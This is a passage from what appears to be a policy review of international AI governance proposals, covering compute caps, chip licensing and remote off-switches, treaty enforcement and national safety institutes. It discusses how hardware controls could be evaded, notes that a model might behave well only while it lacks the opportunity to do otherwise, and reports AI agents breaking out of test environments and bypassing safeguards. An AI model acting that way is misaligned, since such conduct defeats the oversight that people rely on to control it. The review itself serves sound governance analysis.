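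The agreement would have no end date, though the founders could lift its restrictions once they judged AI development safe. A member could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

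This might be enforceable against most members. A founder's compliance would depend almost entirely on goodwill, because a government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. It would presumably also keep its seat on the council during the 12 months, since Article XV does not suspend it. The council would have to approve where any surrendered chips went, so the founder could veto the location.

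Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, make chips that stop working without regular permission from several countries, or put important facilities in third countries. Any of these would make it much harder to leave the agreement suddenly. But they would have to withstand a government's determined attempt to disable them, and the paper cites an estimate that chips this secure would take two to five years to develop.

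### Authoritarian misuse

An authoritarian government might want to register computers, monitor data centres and track researchers anyway. Scher and colleagues are more worried that a company might build a superintelligence that obeyed it, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. The agreement would prevent this and give states time to develop better institutions. Narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries could limit abuse in the meantime.

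This reply is strongest for readers who think someone might soon build a superintelligence and keep it under control. The authors doubt that anyone could, so they think the danger they set against the agreement's surveillance is unlikely to arise in that form. Their case rests instead on the risk of extinction. The proposed safeguards would also be weakest where they were most needed, because control by several countries would at first mean control by the United States and China. A Chinese researcher whom the authorities mistreated in the name of the agreement would have to hope for help from American officials who needed China's cooperation.

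### From missing political will to an agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they want a draft agreement to be ready when it does. MIRI added in May 2026 that many policies lack political support until they suddenly have it. A near miss, public pressure or better-informed politicians could each create that support. In August, MIRI published a framework for predicting which warning shots would lead governments to respond effectively.

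The draft also includes a possible path of smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and would begin to track their own chips. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps. Each step would be useful even if the next one never came, which makes the path more credible than an immediate full halt.

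But MIRI thinks there is little time for a gradual approach. It chose its training limits assuming that the agreement would start one or two years after November 2025. When Scher and colleagues republished the paper in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, the abstract still called the proposal technically sufficient if states implemented it "today", and still warned that new AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. The following month, MIRI published a study of how the growing use of compute after training would affect limits on training.

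## Licensing computing power: Keep the Future Human and a compute-holding organisation

*Keep the Future Human*, a plan published in February 2025 by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, relies mainly on chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to run. Scher and colleagues left such chips out of their draft agreement. Under Aguirre's plan, companies could keep building AI below a cap on compute, which the chips would help enforce. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that sets out the proposal, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build security features into them. He also endorses the more centralised *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

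### Two caps and what counts toward them

The plan would ban training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the same limit as in Forethought's draft treaty. It would also ban running any model at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the second cap equals about 100,000 H100s working at full speed.

Miotti acknowledged in *A Narrow Path* that limits on training do not cover the extra compute a model can use when answering questions. Aguirre's cap on speed addresses this gap, so a developer could not make up for a smaller model by running it on more chips.

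The number of chips the cap allows depends on which kind of arithmetic is counted, and the plan does not specify this. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, costing about $5 million. By that conversion, the cap would allow 100,000 H100s but only 10,000 B200s. But in 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100. It is ten times as fast only when it does much less precise arithmetic. Unless a law specified which arithmetic to count, companies and regulators could calculate speeds for the same cluster that differed severalfold, and so disagree about whether it broke the cap.

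It is also unclear what counts as one system. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* treat a model's running speed as roughly the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. A company serving millions of customers from one huge cluster might therefore break the cap, even if no single answer took much compute. Counting each copy separately would avoid this, but a developer could then run thousands of copies that worked together. Aguirre means the cap to cover connected systems, so inspectors would have to find out which copies were exchanging results.

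For training, the appendixes count every computation that could have changed a model's output, including those used to prepare the data, refine the model and train any larger model that supplied its training material. This closes a loophole called distillation, in which a developer trains a large model, never releases it, and uses its answers to teach a smaller model that stays below the limit. Developers could also reach the limit sooner under this rule. If xAI used Grok 4 to write training data for its next model, the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP behind Grok 4 would use up half the new model's allowance. The count excludes computation behind material that a person has significantly changed, so companies would have a reason to exaggerate how much people had edited.

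Aguirre intends the caps to prevent superintelligence and thinks they would not prevent AGI unless they were quite low. For AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, he relies on national regulators and courts. A developer would have to register the training of a system strong in two of these traits, and get approval in advance for a system strong in all three. Because regulation takes years, he would first make developers of AGI liable for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence.

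The plan would exempt smaller models from this strict liability, with the threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps, or 10²⁶ FLOP for training. By McCandlish's figure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less training than that, although Aguirre's broader count might put some of them above it. A government that chose the highest permitted threshold could therefore exempt models at the frontier.

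### How withholding a licence stops a model

A regulator would grant legal licences to developers, and the chips would also need short-lived licence codes, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares to temporary passwords. Each code lets a chip perform a set amount of work. After that, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another.

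*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design in which manufacturers would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block would control an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. To get permission, a block generates a random number and sends it, through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and sends it back as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

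Since the random number is new each time, an owner cannot reuse an old licence. Restarting the chip does not help either, because the allowance resets to zero. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

The authoriser stops a model by not renewing the licences of the chips running it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner controls what reaches a chip and could block any stop signal.

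The disadvantage is that chips can keep running until their licence expires. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down legitimate users. During a one-week licence, 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed could perform 5 × 10¹⁹ × 604,800 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 30 times what MAGIC would allow for a whole training run. Hourly licences would cut this to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but then any failure at the authoriser would stop every data centre within an hour.

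Whoever held the secret key would control the chips. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign licences. Even a perfect system would stop only the licensed chips, so anyone who had copied a model's weights to other hardware could keep running the model.

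### From an American request to an international agency

Aguirre's example of how governments might introduce the caps has four stages.

| Stage | Who sets the limit | Who receives data on computing | Who can withhold chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-requested pause | US government | No new recipient | Nobody |
| US licensing | US government | Remote "governor" and a US agency | The governor, by default the chip seller |
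| International agreement | Member governments | National agencies and an international agency | Probably each chip's seller |
| International verification | The agency, in agreement with members | The agency, directly from the chips | Not specified |

The US government would begin by asking companies not to start training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there, or use chips manufactured there. The last condition, taken literally, excludes most AI chips, which American companies design but TSMC makes in Taiwan. The United States might lift the pause if other countries did not join it.

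Within about a year, the United States would require companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote governor. Biden's revoked order set its cluster threshold a hundred times higher and required only reports. As the largest seller of AI chips, Nvidia would control most of these permissions and might have to shut down its own customers. Aguirre expects chip companies to cooperate, partly because AI hardware is a small part of most of their businesses, though he notes that Nvidia is an exception.

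In the third stage, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Each country would impose rules at least as strict as the American ones on its own manufacturers, so Chinese companies would presumably hold the keys to Chinese chips. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that didn't join.

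Finally, the chips would report their use directly to the agency. The agency and its members would agree on limits, which would become law in each country, and the agency could lower them as algorithms improved. But Aguirre's example does not give the agency the keys. If a Chinese laboratory exceeded the cap, the agency would know but would still need China to stop it. Aguirre mentions a possible solution in which each chip would require signatures from several governors, such as five out of seven. The United States and China could then share control, but each would have to let foreigners help decide whether its data centres could run.

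Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects countries that import chips to resist a system that lets a few chip-producing states disable their hardware. Aguirre concedes that his plan resembles nationalising computing power, though he prefers this to governments merging with AI companies and taking over the AI itself. He also argues that the plan would need little surveillance, because only a few large companies would have to cooperate and the governing authority would not see their data or models.

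### How ready the chips are

Aguirre wrote in 2025 that AI chips already contained the hardware for a first version of the licensing system. Apple can already lock stolen phones remotely, and Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. A year later, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and was less optimistic about the ones Aguirre's plan needs most. Governments can already use cloud companies' records, power monitoring and physical inspections, but off-switches and licensing built into chips still need research and have no working prototype. Ansari rates control by several parties as "speculative", and the United States and China would need it to share the keys.

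He also doubts that Petrie's security blocks could stay so small once engineers added protection against known attacks. The security features in the H100 protect cloud customers from one another and were not meant to withstand an owner who takes the chip apart. But Ansari does not require perfect security. A government could probably break into individual chips, but breaking into thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the damage.

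Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would need another four years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, better algorithms would weaken the cap. Aguirre mentions a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most advanced AI, keeping the cap equally strict until the chips were widespread, 5.5 to 8 years later, would mean lowering it by a factor of about 150 to 1,500 (2.5⁵·⁵ to 2.5⁸), from 10²⁷ FLOP to somewhere near MAGIC's 10²⁴. Aguirre accepts that at this rate a compute limit would not be useful for very long.

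Tracking chips is much closer to being put into practice than switching them off. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its location tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single cluster at Aguirre's speed cap would contain. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that checking locations is affordable and would produce useful leads, but has significant shortcomings. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

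The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the government would have up to a year to impose any requirement and could choose periodic inspections, which would give owners time to move chips.

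Congress seems more reluctant to require off-switches. Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. But *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Such a law would give the United States part of the tracking in Aguirre's second stage, but not the power to stop a training run.

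### Chips already sold

Redesigning new chips does not change those already made, but manufacturers might add licensing to some of them by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Petrie considers firmware the fastest route but easier to attack, because an attacker might have to defeat only one component. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise describes protection built into hardware as stronger but slower to arrive. Governments could order cloud companies to install an update, but an owner who wanted to break the cap would refuse it.

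Buyers of smuggled chips are the least likely to cooperate. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asia. The low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate, 100,000 smuggled H100s, is enough for one cluster at Aguirre's speed cap. If someone assembled that cluster, no governor could stop them from training past the cap. Until older chips wore out, the plan would therefore need registers and inspections for them, and perhaps the physical consolidation in MIRI's draft.

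### An organisation that holds the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, relies much more on physical control. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) to gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few secure sites. The organisation would start with existing large data centres, gradually merge them, and track new chips from the factory to an approved site. Nobody could do AI research above a compute threshold outside the approved sites, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved.

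The IOCCR would supervise AI development at these sites and monitor everything the AI systems exchanged with the outside world. Member states could use the resulting AI for approved purposes and would share the technologies it produced. A quota system would divide computing power partly by population and need. The proposal's author thinks this is necessary because a cap on training does not remove competition. Two countries with equally capable AI could still race to automate their economies and armies, and a country that kept people in charge of decisions would fall behind.

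This would give one organisation enormous power. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1952, whose High Authority could act quickly but answered to a council of governments and to an assembly that could dismiss it. The comparison is more useful for voting rules than for custody, because the High Authority regulated mines and steelworks but left them with their owners. The IOCCR could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences against its misuse. A large enough minority of states could also order a pause, even if the organisation objected. As trust grew, states would take back more of the computing power and the IOCCR would mainly monitor them.

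### A switch for a minority of states

The proposal divides enforcement between the organisation and its members so that each can act if the other fails. The IOCCR would punish a state by cutting off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models and, for the most serious offences, to computing power in general. This would not work against a state that kept its own chips, or if someone took over the IOCCR, so states would also hold off-switches that did not depend on the organisation.

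About 30% of the members could use these switches together, although the author says the threshold might need to be higher, possibly above 50%. With 20 members and equal votes, six could shut down a project. In Petrie's design, this would be equivalent to requiring at least 15 of the 20 to sign the licences for the project's chips. An offender would have to keep more than 70% of the members on its side to continue, whereas under MIRI's draft the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

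That makes it hard for a powerful state and its allies to protect a dangerous project, and it gives small countries real influence. It also makes the switch easier to misuse. Six countries could threaten to shut down a safe project over a trade dispute, and the threat would grow stronger as economies came to depend on the IOCCR's computers. Raising the threshold would reduce this danger but make it easier for an offender to find enough allies. Accidents are also a problem, because a licence system cannot easily distinguish a government that refuses to sign from one that has lost its connection. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unanswered questions.

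### The option to attack

If the off-switches failed, individual states could attack the data centres, with missiles in extreme cases. The IOCCR would put its sites far from cities to limit casualties. This extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that rival powers would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI, much as nuclear powers deter one another. The author sees the threat of attack as the final protection against the IOCCR, since it would work even if the organisation's leaders ignored every vote.

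The author argues that a missile strike need not lead to nuclear war, partly because Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so this is weak evidence about an attack on a nuclear power in peacetime. A strike would also come only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed. Those steps take time, though, and a government that believed a rival was weeks from superintelligence might skip them.

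States would announce in advance that they might intervene, but would leave the threshold vague to avoid committing themselves to an automatic response. A forum post, *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, argues that uncertainty about when states will act increases the pressure to strike first. This danger would shrink once the IOCCR existed, because any large project outside its sites would clearly break the rules. But the author wants European states to use such warnings before then, to push the United States and China into joining. The author admits being unsure whether this would do more good than harm.

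Concentrating the chips in remote places also makes them an obvious target. A state with a secret stock of chips could destroy the shared sites and be left with more computing power than anyone else. The division of power therefore protects better against abuse by the IOCCR than against war between its members.

### What is left if the off-switches do not work

Aguirre's plan relies mainly on the chip for enforcement, with national law behind it. The deterrence strategy relies first on the body that has custody of the chips and then on the states. The states' collective switch is a kind of control by several parties that Ansari calls speculative. The deterrence strategy therefore needs technology that is even less mature than what the basic version of Aguirre's plan requires, in which a single company holds the keys.

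Without working off-switches, governments that wanted to enforce Aguirre's caps on companies could still do so, but nothing in the chips would restrain a government that did not. Under the deterrence strategy, the IOCCR would still control its sites. Since the United States has received most of the world's AI compute, many of the first sites would probably be there. If it seized them, the other members could not switch the chips off and would have to either accept the seizure or bomb a nuclear power.

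## Oversight above a threshold: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the framework convention

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a large enough training run would be examined, and the developer could continue unless government testers judged the risk unacceptable. Aguirre's caps, by contrast, would stop a run because of its size alone. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed the treaty in Time magazine in 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues published its terms in March 2025. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) makes international action depend on a similar judgement but proposes a much larger set of institutions. Both plans will appeal most to people who expect some advanced AI to be safe enough to build and think experts will be able to tell which.

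### From a threshold to a pause

National AI safety institutes would set and revise the treaty's compute threshold and decide which computation counts towards it. Because Scholefield and colleagues give no figure, they avoid the problem with MAGIC's limit, which was already below the frontier when it was published. But a government reading the text could not tell whether the treaty would cover a few companies or hundreds.

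An institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. This partly addresses the objection from Hausenloy and colleagues that testing a finished model is too late. The testers would have more access than ordinary users. With the fullest access, they could read the model's weights, observe its internal computations, and train it further to see what abilities emerged.

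Accredited private firms could audit the developer's information security and management. They would also assess its "safety culture", an idea from the nuclear industry, where IAEA teams visit sites, read the procedures and interview staff to learn whether they put safety first. AI has little tradition of independent auditing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have chosen.

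An institute could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is below a set limit. The American nuclear regulator, for example, wants the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be less than 1 in 10,000 a year. By early 2025 the British institute had published one sketch of a safety case for AI, covering only cyberattacks.

The paper is less clear about who could order a pause. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed recommendations only let the institutes decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable. If they decide that it is, the member states "should ensure" that the developer stops, and the states bear ultimate responsibility for enforcement. Under these recommendations, a decision against an American company would have no effect until the American government acted on it. The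 recommendations include no penalty for a government that ignores a decision, and no body that other members could complain to.

Unlike MAGIC and the framework convention, the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from these rules. The stricter rule makes sense because an international laboratory could lose control of a model just as a company could. But the treaty would leave companies competing, and so under the same pressure to cut corners that led others to propose a single laboratory.

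### Where earlier proposals agree

Before recommending the treaty, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international AI agreements published since 2023. Most would initially base the threshold on training compute and revise it as algorithms improve. Many also include checks on a developer's security, and several would verify compliance by tracking chips and data centres.

The proposals differ on how often to revise the threshold. Miotti's draft treaty has members meet at least once a year to review it, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. The proposals also differ on the number of thresholds. A treaty by Tolga Bilge, later a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, would set two. Only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 20 times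 that upper limit, so even the joint laboratory could not have trained it.

A deeper disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will in practice have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests whose results nobody could dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with an AI's help. Righetti's approach fits better with how governments behave, but it allows development to continue until someone has run a convincing test.

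The proposals also differ on whether states need a treaty. Some researchers think negotiating one would take too long and prefer voluntary codes and standards. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify whole countries. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a country that wanted to sell AI abroad would have a reason to comply. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty, but consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement.

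They consider customs records and financial intelligence the most feasible verification methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections and controls built into chips. Aguirre's plan depends most on chip controls, which they rank last.

### A general treaty, then protocols

Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote their proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would agree in the framework convention itself only on a general objective, some principles and a regular conference of members. Binding commitments would come in separate protocols that states could negotiate and sign one at a time. The UN's climate convention has this structure, and the Council of Europe has adopted a framework convention on AI.

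The proposal lists nine possible protocols, including ones on access to AI, military use, and the concentration of power. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with public safety, because a catastrophe might be only a few years away and every state has an interest in avoiding it. A core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere.

They also want early promises about sharing the wealth AI creates, since people accept redistribution more readily before they know who will gain. Under the existing Windfall Clause proposal, AI companies would promise to give away profits above a level such as 1% of world economic output, or roughly a trillion dollars a year at today's prices. Because the threshold is so high, the promise costs a company very little when it signs.

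A general convention is easier for states to sign because it requires little of them, but they may go no further than signing it. The climate convention took effect in 1994, and global emissions have grown since. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, therefore recommend naming the protocols in advance, setting a timetable for negotiating them, and settling the means of verification at the start. Cass-Beggs and colleagues name possible protocols but set no dates, and they would leave most new institutions for later so that states can agree quickly.

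### Four tiers and five institutions

The safety protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world.

| Tier | Assessed global risk | Who may develop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Two | Manageable | Holders of a licence that meets common standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards lower the risk |

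National authorities could issue the tier two licences. To get one, a company might need an outside safety evaluation and enough security to keep skilled hackers from stealing its model. Tier three is a smaller version of MAGIC's monopoly, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it for the same reason, to remove the competition that rewards carelessness.

Suppose a company planned a model much more capable than any before it. A scientific commission would estimate the risk from models of that type. A council, which would make the political decisions, would already have set the range of risk for each tier. If the estimate fell in tier three, the company could not build the model, but the joint laboratory could if an agency recommended it and the council agreed that the benefits justified it. The agency would also write the licensing standards, check that states enforced them, and issue licences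 in countries without a suitable authority. If a state disputed the decision, an adjudicator would hear the case and could recommend a penalty to the council.

Under this arrangement, scientists would estimate how dangerous a model is and politicians would decide how much danger to accept, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives both tasks to the same institutes. But every difficult case would end at the council, and the proposal includes no voting rule. If each member had a veto, the United States and China could each protect their own companies, but if a majority could overrule them, they might not join.

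The same institutions could work in different futures. If AI improved slowly and researchers learned to control it, the joint laboratory would have almost nothing to do. If AI improved quickly and researchers had not learned to control it, licensing would become much stricter and even the laboratory would refrain from training the strongest models it could. States could therefore sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI will be, which makes the protocol easier to join than MIRI's halt. But they would have to settle that disagreement later, possibly within weeks and with a valuable product at stake.

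### Judging a risk before it is plain

In both plans, someone has to judge a risk unacceptable before it causes a disaster. Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but states would stop development only if the institutes "determine" that it does. These two tests leave a gap, because the evidence about a model could easily be too weak to support either conclusion.

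In 2026 many frontier models probably can't be shown to be either safe or dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the treaty's institutes had to be convinced that a model was safe, they could hardly approve the next generation, and the treaty would work much like a halt. If they had to prove that a model was dangerous, the treaty would stop few models until something had gone badly wrong.

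Evaluations are good at showing that a model can do something. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Evaluations are much worse at ruling out a capability, because a small change to the instructions may produce a different result, and testers cannot think of every dangerous situation. A high score also does not always mean danger, since a model may answer biology questions well without being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. The American institute's guidance on measuring "uplift" (how much AI help improves what people can do) was still a draft in late 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027.

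Testing is far from meeting the nuclear standard. If a model behaves safely in *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such tests is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If people used that model a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 100 times a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests. That assumption is in doubt for loss of control, because a model might behave well only while it lacks the opportunity to do otherwise.

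To handle such uncertainty, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that the commission collect a reasonable range of estimates and that the most cautious ones guide the decision. If experts put a model's annual chance of causing a global catastrophe anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, it would count as one in a hundred under the protocol. This would give developers a strong reason to pay for better ways of measuring risk.

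The dispute would shift to which estimates are reasonable. In the survey that Scher and colleagues cite, many AI researchers saw a serious chance of disaster from AI that outperforms people at every task. A commission would have to forbid such AI if it accepted their estimates, but might license it if it dismissed them. Governments would know this when they appointed the scientists.

The proposal also cites the nuclear limit on reactor core damage, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, as an example of how other industries set a tolerable risk. But it defines risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, and core damage usually kills few people or none. The same annual chance of killing all eight billion people would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. A consistent limit for human extinction would have to be many thousands of times stricter, and no test of an AI model could come close to showing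 that the model met it.

Real accidents may do more than evaluations to persuade governments. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to harm they have seen, so they want companies to report incidents. By November 2026 a British parliamentary committee had listed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Such incidents make the danger more believable, but they do not show an institute how to measure the danger of the next model.

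The Existential Risk Observatory points out that a safe AI may be unable to stop somebody else's unsafe one, and that researchers have done little to find out whether defence would be easier than attack. Its treaty would therefore have to stay in force even after the first AI was correctly approved as safe. The treaty does not address what a government might do with an obedient superintelligence.

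### The British institute: expertise without powers

Both plans rely heavily on national AI safety institutes. Britain's, one of the strongest, opened in November 2023, and about ten other countries have since created similar ones. But the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

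On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the institute thinks its model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee also found that Britain has no defined thresholds for acceptable risk and lacks powers to stop a company from deploying a model. The institute therefore has the expertise that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would need from it, but lacks most of the rest.

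*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the British government announced plans in October to change some laws and improve its response to AI incidents. Even a stronger law would have limited reach because most leading developers are based abroad, which is one reason for Britain to want an international agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, is seeking a G20 deal in 2027 on keeping AI under human control, and the committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention that year.

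### The American institute's new mission

The treaty depends more on the American institute because so many frontier developers are American. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues warn that tests requiring deep access and security clearance may be possible only in a developer's own country. Other members would then have to accept American findings about American companies. British and American testers jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which shows that they can work together.

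The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with companies and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among its examples. The treaty calls for stopping a model before the harm is plain, which an institute cannot easily do if it waits for a risk to be demonstrable.

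CAISI's mission also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If it joined a treaty body, it would be expected to help restrain American companies while also defending American interests against foreign restraint.

The US centre's independence is also in doubt. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials say that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. The centre could use both, since it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems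 perform, so other countries would have little basis for trusting its judgement.

Some of the work has gone to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director sets a classified standard for AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch the director's mistakes, and proposes that government-funded research centres check the standards. The intelligence officials involved in testing may know more about cyberattacks than CAISSI does, but an ally could not recognise the results of a secret test without knowing what the test measured.

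### A network without China

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco in November 2024, and described their institutes as technical organisations. The members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs both the United States and China, so the network could not run it unless China joined, which would probably require a new Chinese institution.

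In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on the science of measurement. Both plans need better measurement, and the network has since met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice. The members exchange knowledge, but none has agreed to be bound by another's findings.

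The framework convention would rely on national bodies somewhat less. Its agency would accredit them and could do their work in countries that had none, so in principle it could refuse to accredit an institute that had lost its independence. But if that institute were CAISSI, the agency would need American permission to test American models itself, and CAISSI's mission gives it a reason to advise against giving that permission.

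## What international AI agreements already adopted allow

States have adopted a framework convention on AI, but it creates none of the five institutions that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want. They have also set up two UN bodies, signed a series of summit declarations and, in the European Union, passed a law. Of these, only the EU law lets officials above the national level order a company to withdraw an AI model.

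### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and lists 21 signatories as of June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China.

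The convention does not bind anyone until it enters into force. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), that happens three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. If all four arrived on 10 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The official register gives no date of entry into force, though some websites already describe the convention as in force.

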